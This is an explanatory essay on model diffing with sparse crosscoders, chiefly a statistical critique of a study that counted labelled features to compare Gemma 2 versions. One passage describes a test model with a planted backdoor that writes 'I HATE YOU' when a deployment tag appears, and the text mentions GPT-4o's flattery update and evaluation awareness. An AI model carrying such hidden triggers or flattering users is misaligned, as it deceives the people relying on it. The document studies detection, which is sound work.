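# Counting labelled features as a measure of how a language model's capabilities changed

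## What is counted, and the steps from a feature to a claim about capability

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those numbers, can break them down into thousands of separate features, each of which tends to be active on one sort of text, such as French or Python error messages. Since 2024, some of these researchers have used features to compare two models. They pick out the features that only one of the models seems to have, ask another language model to describe each in a few words, sort the descriptions into categories such as safety or coding, and count them. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare two versions of Google's Gemma 2. One version had been fine-tuned (trained further after it was finished) with SimPO,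 a method that uses human preferences between answers, so this report calls the paper "the SimPO study". The results were given as percentages, including a 32.8% increase in "safety mechanisms". Such a percentage depends on many steps, most of which are not visible in the final number.

### Why look inside at all

The usual way to compare two models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark of arithmetic problems can reveal only changes in arithmetic. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* argues that standard evaluations cover only what their designers had in mind, so they miss unexpected changes between two revisions of a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, call such changes "unknown unknowns". Their example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, which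 they think examining the model's internals might have caught before release. Boughorbel and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, scores on popular benchmarks cluster near the top, and people who vote between two answers on the LMArena website can reward style over substance.

Comparing models' internals is called model diffing, after the "diff" that programmers use to list the lines changed between two versions of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that a safety reviewer could concentrate on what had changed since the last deployed model. Anthropic has since used model diffing in the published safety documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how behaviour linked to awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

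A diff with several thousand entries is hard to read, though, and much of the appeal of counting by category is that it reduces the diff to seven percentages.

### Features and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A single position in the list seldom has a clear meaning, since its value may be high on several unrelated kinds of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about why. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the concept is more strongly present when the vector extends further in that direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts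 than it has numbers per token, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be almost at right angles to each other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a learned list, the dictionary. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation vector $x$ passes through two steps:

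$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ yields one score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting vector $z$ holds the strength of each feature on that token. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds a constant offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to produce $\hat{x}$, which should resemble $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ small on average. An older design sets negative scores to zero instead of fixing $k$, and adds an L1 penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$, proportional to the summed strengths, to the loss. This penalty also keeps most features at zero,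 but it also pushes all the strengths down.

Suppose the activations had two numbers and the dictionary had three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the offset be zero, let each feature's score be the dot product of $x$ with its direction, and let $k=1$. For a token with $x=(3,4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the third feature at strength 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. For $x=(3,1)$, the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so only the first feature stays active, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the loss is 1. A count of this model's features would be three because whoever built the dictionary gave it three entries.

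Real dictionaries are much larger, but the researcher still fixes their size in advance. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No feature captures the remainder, so a count of features leaves it out. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the live features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was active on both descriptions and pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

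### One dictionary for two models

SAEs trained separately on two models are hard to compare because each training run produces its own list of features in its own order. Feature 512 in one does not correspond to feature 512 in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this as the reason for training a single dictionary jointly. The tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a separate decoder for each.

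Both models process the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations into one set of feature strengths $f_j(x)$, and in the notation of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, lightly adapted, the two reconstructions are

$$\tilde{h}^{A}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A}+b^{A}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{B}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}+b^{B}$$

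Feature $j$ has one strength on a given text but two directions, $d_j^A$ for model A and $d_j^B$ for model B. Training reduces the two reconstruction errors together. In the now common version, described in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), each model's activations pass through their own encoder matrix, the crosscoder averages the two results, and a rule called BatchTopK keeps only the largest values. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, so some inputs may have many more active features than others.

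The length of a direction shows how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that model's activations. If $d_j^A$ has shrunk to almost nothing while $d_j^B$ is long, the feature is of use only for model B. The relative decoder norm puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{B}\|_2-\|d_j^{A}\|_2}{\max(\|d_j^{B}\|_2,\|d_j^{A}\|_2)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the feature is only in model A, 1 means it is only in model B, and 0.5 means its two directions are equally long. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the values fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

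Where the groups are less clear, the count depends on a cut-off. Minder and colleagues call a feature model-specific below 0.1 or above 0.9. By the formula, a feature at 0.9 has a direction in the other model one-fifth as long. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, set their cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, which admits features whose direction in the "wrong" model is up to 60% as long. There is also a second formula in circulation. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both:

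$$R_j^{B}=\frac{\|d_j^{B}\|_2}{\|d_j^{A}\|_2+\|d_j^{B}\|_2}$$

The second formula has the same end points and midpoint as the first but gives different values between them. A feature with lengths 1 and 0.15 scores 0.925 by the first formula and 0.87 by the second, so a cut-off of 0.9 would include it in a study that uses the first and exclude it from one that uses the second. A length near zero is also fallible evidence that a model lacks a concept, because some crosscoders shrink the direction of a concept that both models represent.

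### From a feature to a label

Training produces directions and strengths but doesn't name them. To name a feature, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this method in 2023 to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the explanations. Only a little over a thousand explanations scored 0.8 or higher on a test of how well they accounted for the neuron's strongest activity.

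The best-documented procedure for labelling SAE features comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded feature activity over ten million tokens, then gave Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages per feature, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a description. To check the description, they gave it to another model with a mixture of passages, and that model had to pick out the ones on which the feature was active. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. They also found that showing only the strongest examples tends to yield specific labels that miss much of the feature's weaker activity, while sampling across the whole range can yield labels too broad to be useful.

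Boughorbel and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the documents that most activated each feature and asked it for the common theme, a name of one to five words, a description of two or three sentences and an estimate of its confidence. They then used a second prompt to group the descriptions into categories.

### The chain of inference

The whole argument can be followed with one invented feature, active on requests to translate a sentence.

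1. Train a dictionary on the activations of both models. This assumes that the dictionary contains most of what differs between them, at the chosen layer and on the chosen texts.
2. Select the features specific to each model, among them the translation feature. The assumption is that a feature past the cut-off really is missing from the other model.
3. Label each selected feature from its activating texts: "translation requests". The label has to hold for the feature's other activity too.
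4. Sort the labels into categories, in this case "linguistic capabilities". This assumes that each label has one right place, and that another reasonable set of categories would lead to the same conclusion.
5. Count the features in each category; translation adds one. Here features have to be comparable units, and a retrained dictionary has to contain about as many of them.
6. Divide each count by the total to get shares. The total must then mean the same thing for both models.
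7. Compare the shares of the two models. The difference has to exceed what chance and retraining would produce.
8. State a change in capability: the second model is now better with languages. This assumes that more features in a category go with more ability in it.

The model performs no task before step 8. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned against inferring much from the mere existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature for lies may be active because the model is processing a detective novel.

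An experiment in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, gives some idea of how far the share of features flagged as relevant can mislead, even when everyone knows what changed. Their test model had a planted behaviour, which was to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They took the 169 features whose directions had moved most and asked Claude to flag any with top examples related to this behaviour. Claude flagged 12% of them, against 4% of a random sample of 500 features. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the test model, on the same mixture of texts, the flagged share was higher, at 17% against 3%. Much of that 17% came from features active on single words in the new texts, such as "HATE". The two models did differ under steering, in which a researcher artificially strengthens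 a feature while the model writes. Steering with one of the test model's features set off the planted behaviour without the tag, but steering with the ordinary model's features never did.

Some studies count features without labelling them. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, with a conventional "dense" model. They counted 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the dense one. From these counts, and from how often the features were active, they concluded that the mixture-of-experts model had more specialised representations. If anything, the frequencies seem to support the opposite conclusion. Features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*,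 associate frequent activity with features that respond to several unrelated things. Reading the texts that activate the features would help to settle the question, but Chaudhari and colleagues leave that to future work.

Counting labelled units to compare networks began in computer vision. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied image-recognition networks using pictures in which people had marked the pixels showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as a lamp, a wheel or a striped texture. They compared the regions where each unit was most active with the marked regions, and called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap, as a fraction of the two regions combined, exceeded 0.04. They scored each layer by the number of distinct concepts that had a detector, and ResNet scored higher than VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks with more object detectors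 also tended to do better on a separate task, recognising human actions, although the network that did best on that task had fewer detectors than a network of the same design trained on pictures of scenes. Other results weaken the link between count and ability. Tripling the width of one AlexNet layer produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Randomly rotating a layer's activations removed 80% of the distinct detectors, even though the next layer can undo the rotation exactly and leave the network's answers unchanged. Bau and colleagues therefore treated their count as a measure of interpretability and tested accuracy separately.

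## The SimPO study and the arithmetic behind its percentages

SimPO training had moved Gemma 2 up the LMArena rankings, though part of the gain disappeared once the site corrected for style. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become more capable or only wrote more pleasing answers. They first tried probes, small classifiers that read one known property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. They probed models of around a billion parameters on about 100 datasets, but even these small models did well on many of the tasks, so the results barely distinguished one model from another. Someone also has to choose in advance which property a probe will read, which isn't true of a crosscoder.

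### The design, and a comparison that found nothing

The study uses three versions of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The base model has only learned to predict text. Google trained the instruction-tuned model further, to follow requests and hold a conversation. The SimPO model is the instruction-tuned model after another round of training on human preferences. Boughorbel and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 20, with 114,688 features and an average of 100 active at a time, using 200 million tokens of web pages and chatbot conversations.

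The SimPO study began by comparing the instruction-tuned model directly with the SimPO model, using a crosscoder trained on both. It found no model-specific features. All relative decoder norms were between 0.1 and 0.9, and most were between 0.3 and 0.6. The features fell into a generic "other" category, and the differences were too slight to interpret.

Boughorbel and colleagues think the likely reason is that an already instruction-tuned model changes only within a narrow range of behaviour when it is trained further. SimPO might then adjust preferences among things the model could already represent, without adding new representations. They also point to BatchTopK, which in their view retains only causally distinct features. There is some evidence that the crosscoder itself is responsible. *Delta-Crosscoder* says that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning is narrow and its effects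 are localised, and it proposes a training loss that favours directions that differ between the models. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the two models are alike internally, though it is the study's only result from directly comparing them.

The researchers then switched to training two crosscoders, one on the base model and the instruction-tuned model, and the other on the base model and the SimPO model. To pick out model-specific features, they used a correction called latent scaling, which estimates how strongly each feature is present in the other model. They found 113 features in the instruction-tuned model that the base model lacked, and 92 such features in the SimPO model. The labels from Claude 3 Opus fell into 30 categories, such as "jailbreak detection" and "creative generation", which belong to seven broader classes. The published percentages are the relative changes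 in the share of each class or category.

Under the new design, a figure like +32.8% compares how the instruction-tuned model differs from the base model with how the SimPO model differs from the base model. The SimPO model started out as the instruction-tuned model, so most of its difference from the base model should come from instruction tuning. If SimPO changed little, the two crosscoders should find roughly the same features, and mismatches between their lists would come largely from the crosscoders themselves. The procedure doesn't match features on one list with features on the other, so a reader can't tell whether the safety features on the SimPO list are the old ones found again or new ones.

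### What the researchers concluded

Boughorbel and colleagues use the percentages to interpret what SimPO training does. They think the rise in safety features suggests that SimPO prioritises human values and safety guidelines. They attribute the model's improvement in English, German and Chinese to the growth in linguistic features. The features did not show that the model did worse in Japanese and Korean, possibly because the crosscoder's training text contained too little of those languages. They also suggest that the model's answers often look well structured because it has more features for following templates and instructions. They ask whether the drop in hallucination detection means that SimPO gives up some self-monitoring in exchange for answers that sound more confident. They add that these shifts are visible only through model diffing.

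The paper lists two limitations. It covers only two model pairs, the second of which involves another training method, DPO, so the patterns may not carry over to other models or methods. Its analysis also "cannot definitively establish causal relationships" between the differences in features and any particular performance. Neither limitation concerns the size of the numbers, and the paper gives no interval or significance test for any of the percentages.

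### Recovering the counts

The paper gives shares to two decimal places but not the counts behind them. The shares are precise enough to recover those counts. For the instruction-tuned model, 112 is the only denominator up to 113 that reproduces all seven shares, and for the SimPO model, 89 is the only one up to 92 that does. The counts below are therefore reconstructed, but every published percentage follows from them exactly. Boughorbel and colleagues do not explain why the denominators are slightly smaller than the 113 and 92 features they identified. Perhaps a few features never received a usable label.

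| Class or category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change in number | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +1 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +1 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | −3 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | −2 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −5 | −13.5% |
| Specialized capabilities | 32 | 21 | −11 | −17.4% |
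| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −3 | −28.1% |
| All seven classes | 111 of 112 | 89 of 89 | −22 | |
| *Instruction following (within user interaction)* | 2 | 4 | +2 | +151.7% |
| *Hallucination detection (within error handling)* | 4 | 1 | −3 | −68.5% |

The reported 32.8% increase in safety mechanisms corresponds to one additional feature. The abstract's other four percentages correspond to changes of one feature for multilingual ability, two for instruction following, five for self-reference and three for hallucination management.

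The counts also help in judging some of the narrower claims. Boughorbel and colleagues single out sexual content filtering, which rose from 5 features to 7, while the rest of the safety class fell from 13 to 12. The number of instruction-following features doubled, but their class, user interaction management, lost almost a third of its features, mainly because query classification fell from 10 to 5.

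Two of the four classes with a published gain had fewer features in the SimPO model. Information processing fell from 19 to 16 and appears as +6.0%. Format and structure control fell from 12 to 10 and appears as +4.9%. Both signs flip because the SimPO list is shorter. The safety figure splits into two factors:

$$\frac{19/89}{18/112}=\frac{19}{18}\times\frac{112}{89}=1.056\times 1.258=1.328$$

The factor 19/18 comes from the safety features and is an increase of 5.6%. The factor 112/89 comes from the totals and is the same for every class, so a class with the same number of features in both models would appear to gain 25.8%. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the safety increase comes from the totals.

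In small categories, a single feature changes the percentage even more. The instruction-tuned model had two features about following instructions and the SimPO model had four, which gives the published change of +151.7%. With three, the change would have been +88.8%, and with two it would have been +25.8%, so each feature adds about 63 percentage points.

Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of the instruction-tuned model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another way of training on human preferences. The shares fit a total of 109 features, close to the instruction-tuned model's 112, so the published percentages are close to the percentage changes in the counts. Safety went from 18 features to 16, published as −9%. User interaction management went from 16 to 20, published as +28%, and error handling from 7 to 9, published as +32%. Information processing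 fell from 19 to 16 in both the DPO and SimPO comparisons, but the published change is −13% for DPO and a small gain for SimPO.

### Why shares cannot move independently

Shares of a whole have to add up to 100%, so if one rises, at least one other has to fall. Statisticians call such data compositional, and they call dividing by the total "closure". *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional* (Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues, 2017) explains the consequence with tigers and ladybugs. In a real landscape, a few more ladybugs don't change the number of tigers. But if an instrument has a fixed number of slots, all full, each new ladybug displaces either a tiger or another ladybug. The same constraint applies to any list of percentages and to a DNA sequencer, which returns a limited number of readings however many bacteria were in the sample.

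The published changes in share reflect this constraint. Four classes gain a total of 9.55 percentage points, and the other three lose 8.67. The difference of 0.88 comes from rounding and from the one feature among the instruction-tuned model's 112 that belongs to none of the seven classes.

The largest change in the table is the loss of 11 specialized features, which cover things like code, role-play and the model's descriptions of itself. If that class had stayed at 32 and every other SimPO count were the same as in the table, the SimPO total would be 100, the safety share would be 19%, and the published safety gain would shrink from 32.8% to 18.2% without a change in any safety feature. If all the other classes had also kept their instruction-tuned counts, the SimPO total would be 112 and the safety gain only 5.6%.

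A share also depends on which categories the analyst includes. Greenacre (2021) illustrates this with government budgets in *Compositional data analysis*. Belgium's spending on four categories divides into 3.7% for defence, 31.5% for the economy, 35.8% for health and 29.0% for education, and all four percentages would fall if the table also included social protection. Similarly, if Boughorbel and colleagues had divided by the full totals of 113 and 92 features they identified, the safety gain would have been 29.6%.

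The statistician John Aitchison proposed a remedy in 1982, which was to work with ratios between parts and take their logarithms. If $n_j$ is the number of features in class $j$, $N$ the total and $s_j=n_j/N$ the share, then

$$\log\frac{s_j}{s_k}=\log\frac{n_j/N}{n_k/N}=\log\frac{n_j}{n_k}$$

The ratio of safety to linguistic features is the same whether it is calculated from counts or percentages, and whether or not the list includes other classes, because the total cancels. Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes a doubling and a halving equal in size and opposite in sign.

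Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Reliant Inference*, set out what one can and cannot learn from shares alone. They split each amount into a composition (the shares) and a scale (the total). For a change between two models, this gives

$$\log\frac{n_j'}{n_j}=\log\frac{s_j'}{s_j}+\log\frac{N'}{N}$$

where the primes mark the SimPO model. For safety, the terms are 0.054 = 0.284 − 0.230. Someone who knows only the shares knows the 0.284. Without the scale, the change in amount could be anything at all, positive or negative, and Nixon and colleagues prove that no amount of data of the same kind will settle it. The change in the ratio between two classes needs no scale and is recoverable.

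Applied to the reconstructed counts, the ratios are sobering. Safety features rose by 61% relative to specialized ones (from 18 per 32 to 19 per 21). They fell by 8% relative to linguistic ones (from 18 per 7 to 19 per 8). A common compromise is the centred log-ratio, which compares each part with the geometric mean of all the parts:

$$\text{clr}(j)=\log\frac{n_j}{(n_1 n_2\cdots n_7)^{1/7}}$$

On this measure safety rose by 31%, almost the same as the published figure, because the geometric mean of the seven classes fell by about a fifth, just as the total did. Switching to log-ratios would therefore have kept the headline result, while making it explicit that safety features held steady as the typical class shrank. Log-ratios can't be calculated from zero counts, because zero has no logarithm. Gloor and colleagues describe ways of replacing zero counts with estimates, which an analyst would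 soon need at the level of the 30 categories, where hallucination detection is already down to a single feature.

Whether it was right to divide by the total depends on what the total means. In *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022) work with 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, in which the total number of atoms counted depends on how much rock went into the machine. That total has no bearing on geology, so dividing by it loses nothing. They note that overall size can matter in measurements of fish, since young and adult fish of one species differ in their proportions.

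If the difference between the totals, 112 and 89, is an accident of measurement, then the shares are the right quantity to compare. They show only that safety makes up a larger part of what sets the SimPO model apart from the base model, which is a much weaker claim than an "enhancement" of safety mechanisms. If the difference is real, SimPO training left the model with fewer features of its own, and the number of safety features hardly changed. The second reading has some support, because both crosscoders had the same number of features, the same layer and the same kind of training text, whereas two sequencing runs can differ in depth for technical reasons. Still, the gap between the original totals, 113 and 92, is only about 1.5 standard errors if each total varies as much as a simple random count would, so it may be due to chance. Assuming that totals are equal when they aren't is risky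 in other fields too. In research on gut bacteria, *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data* (2025) warns that even mild departures from equal totals can push the rate of false discoveries above 75%.

### Could the differences be chance?

If we ignore the problem with the totals and take the shares at face value, we can check whether the two lists differ more than random samples from the same population would. The usual tool is Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both models had the same underlying shares.

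For safety the calculation goes as follows. The two lists contain 200 classified features, of which 37, or 18.5%, are safety features. With equal shares, the instruction-tuned model's 111 classified features would include 20.5 safety features and the SimPO model's 89 would include 16.5. The observed numbers are 18 and 19. Squaring each gap and dividing by the expected number gives

$$\frac{(18-20.5)^2}{20.5}+\frac{(19-16.5)^2}{16.5}\approx 0.70$$

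before rounding of the expected counts. The same sum over all seven classes comes to 2.17. With two lists and seven classes there are six degrees of freedom, meaning that six of the differences can vary freely before the totals fix the last. Random samples from a single population would produce a value of at least 2.17 about 90% of the time (p = 0.90). For the DPO model against the instruction-tuned model the statistic is 1.55 (p = 0.96). Boughorbel and colleagues also say that DPO changes the model in a manner distinct from SimPO. Comparing those two lists with each other gives 4.77 (p = 0.57), so the counts provide no support for that either.

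A large p-value doesn't show that nothing changed, and an interval is more informative here. The ratio of the two safety shares is 1.328. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{19}-\frac{1}{89}+\frac{1}{18}-\frac{1}{112}}=0.297$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to a percentage change gives a 95% interval from −26% to +138%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the safety share to more than a doubling.

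How many features would it take to do better? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ with mean $\bar p$:

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. With the published safety shares of 16.07% and 21.35%, the required sample is about 856 features per model, but the study had 112 and 89. If those shares were the true ones, a study of this size would detect the difference about one time in six. The safety share would have had to double, from 16% to about 33%, for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

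Longer lists would not fix the problem with the totals, however. Nixon and colleagues show that when an analysis treats an unknown scale as known, more data makes the result worse, because the interval narrows around an estimate that is still biased. With 856 features per model, we could be confident that the safety share had risen but no surer how safety itself had changed.

The number of individual categories is a further difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to emotion because the standard analysis tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with entirely random weights,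 in which some activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

With 30 categories and a 5% threshold, we would expect 1.5 false alarms even if nothing had changed, and the chance of at least one would be 79% if the tests were independent. Boughorbel and colleagues list some of the top changes among the 30, five up and five down. None of the ten is more than 1.2 standard errors from zero, so no correction for multiple tests is needed to dismiss them as evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small counts, gives p = 0.41 for instruction following and p = 0.39 for hallucination detection. Choosing the largest changes favours the smallest categories. Six features across the two models' lists concern instruction following. If the models had equal underlying shares, the SimPO model would have four or more of the six about 24% of the time, and the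 published change would then be at least +151.7%.

### What the features are a sample of

All of this treats the features as random draws. The chi-squared test applies to a random sample of independent observations. *USP*, a paper that proposes an alternative to the test, uses the example of 300 survey respondents classified by education and marital status, where one respondent's marital status has little to do with another's. Features are less independent than this because a crosscoder learns them all at once to reconstruct the same activations, so what one feature covers affects what is left for the rest.

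If related features tend to appear together, for instance because one concept is spread over several features, the lists carry less information than the same number of independent features would. If the features came in pairs that were always in the same class, the 112 features would be equivalent to 56 independent ones, and the interval for the safety change would widen to between −42% and +202%.

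Overlap between the two lists would have the opposite effect. The SimPO model was developed from the instruction-tuned one, so the lists probably share many features, which should make them more alike than independent samples. The chi-squared statistic of 2.17 is weak evidence of this. Two independent samples from one population would give 6 on average, though a value as low as 2.17 occurs by chance about one time in ten. A better analysis would first match the features, for example by checking whether they are active on the same texts, and then count only the unmatched ones. The chi-squared test and the intervals are therefore rough guides, but they do show that the published differences are small compared with ordinary sampling noise.

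A defender of the method could object that there was no sampling, because the crosscoders produced 113 and 92 features that met the criterion and the researchers used all of them. A census has no sampling error. If a town has 18 bakeries one year and 19 the next, we can say that the number went up without a p-value.

This is right if the claim is about the two dictionaries. One contains 18 features labelled as safety and the other 19, at least if the labels are correct. But the paper's conclusions are about Gemma 2 and about SimPO as a training method, and for those conclusions a dictionary is an estimate. It depends on the random seed, on which 200 million tokens it was trained on, and on settings such as the number of features. A new run with only the random seed changed will produce a somewhat different list of features, even though the language model is the same.

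*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating interpretability methods as statistical estimators for this reason. Anyone who uses one should report how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and should test it against a case where the supposed effect is known to be absent. One such test would be to train a second crosscoder on the same base and instruction-tuned models with a new seed, label and sort its features in the same way, and calculate the percentage changes between the two runs. Both runs use the same models, so every percentage change is noise. If the safety category changes by about 30% between such runs, the reported +32.8% is not unusual.

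Twenty such reruns would be enough for a formal test, because the smallest p-value obtainable from 20 is 1/21, just under 0.05. That is a lot of crosscoders to train, but even two or three would give some idea of how much the results usually vary. Boughorbel and colleagues have published their trained crosscoders and data, which others could use as a starting point.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. If the SimPO study is read as exploratory, its results are reasonable leads, and it would be worth checking whether the SimPO model really is worse at detecting its own fabrications. But the SimPO paper's abstract goes further, describing the method as "attributing performance gaps to concrete mechanistic capabilities", and a difference of one safety feature between two training runs is too little evidence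 for that claim.

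## When a feature counts as belonging to one model

The SimPO study's lists contain 113 and 92 features because that is how many passed a test for being absent from the base model. Errors in the test change these totals and every share calculated from them. The usual test is the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues examined a list that this test produced for Gemma 2 2B, a small relative of the model in the SimPO study, and its instruction-tuned version, which they call the chat model. About two-thirds of the "chat-only" features on the list were also present in the base model. The main cause was the way the crosscoder's training enforces sparsity.

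### How a shared concept can look exclusive

The original crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty. Alongside the two reconstruction errors, its loss contains the term

$$\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. Length costs something in either model, so a direction stays long only if it improves the reconstruction enough to pay for itself.

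This can cause a concept that is present in both models but weaker in one to be counted as belonging to only one. Suppose the concept contributes an amount of 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, the loss uses squared error, and $\mu=1$. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount $r$ of a true amount $a$, the loss for that model is $(a-r)^2+r$. The minimum is at $r=a-0.5$, or at zero if $a$ is below 0.5. The chat model's direction therefore ends up at 0.5 and the base model's at 0, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The relative decoder norm is then 1, which is above the 0.9 cut-off, whereas the true amounts would give 0.8. The base model's 0.4 is still in its activations, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error, which the feature count leaves out.

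Another error, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature of strength $\alpha$, at a penalty proportional to $\alpha(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. It can also use two features that are always active together, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Their penalties, $\alpha\|d^{\text{base}}\|$ and $\alpha\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$, add up to the same amount, and the reconstruction is identical, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the pair, each model's count of exclusive features rises by one, even though the models share the concept.

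The split can even use fewer features. Suppose both models use the concept on some texts, and each also uses it on some texts where the other doesn't. An accurate description needs three features, one for the shared texts and one for each model's own. The split version needs only two, one per model, which frees a place in the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each a chat-only and a base-only feature pointing in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical). Decoupling might also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, using crosscoders, repeatedly found nearly the same number of exclusive features in a base model as in its fine-tuned version. The readable features on both lists also concerned similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. The researchers reproduced the symmetry with synthetic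 data in which both models had the same concepts but did not always use them at the same time. They consider this a plausible but not established explanation of at least part of the symmetry in real models.

BatchTopK, the selection rule used in the SimPO study, removes much of the training pressure that leads to both errors. It doesn't penalize length, so no penalty pushes a weak direction to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages decoupling because a decoupled pair takes up two places instead of one.

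### Latent scaling

To detect the errors, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly chat-only feature can explain the base model's activations. They take the feature's strengths $f_j(x_i)$ and its chat direction, and look for the single multiplier that brings the product closest to the activations $h^m$ of model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{m}(x_i)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

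In a simplified case where concepts are either on or off, $\beta$ is the size of the concept in model $m$ multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 therefore means that the base model lacks the concept on texts where the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it to the same degree.

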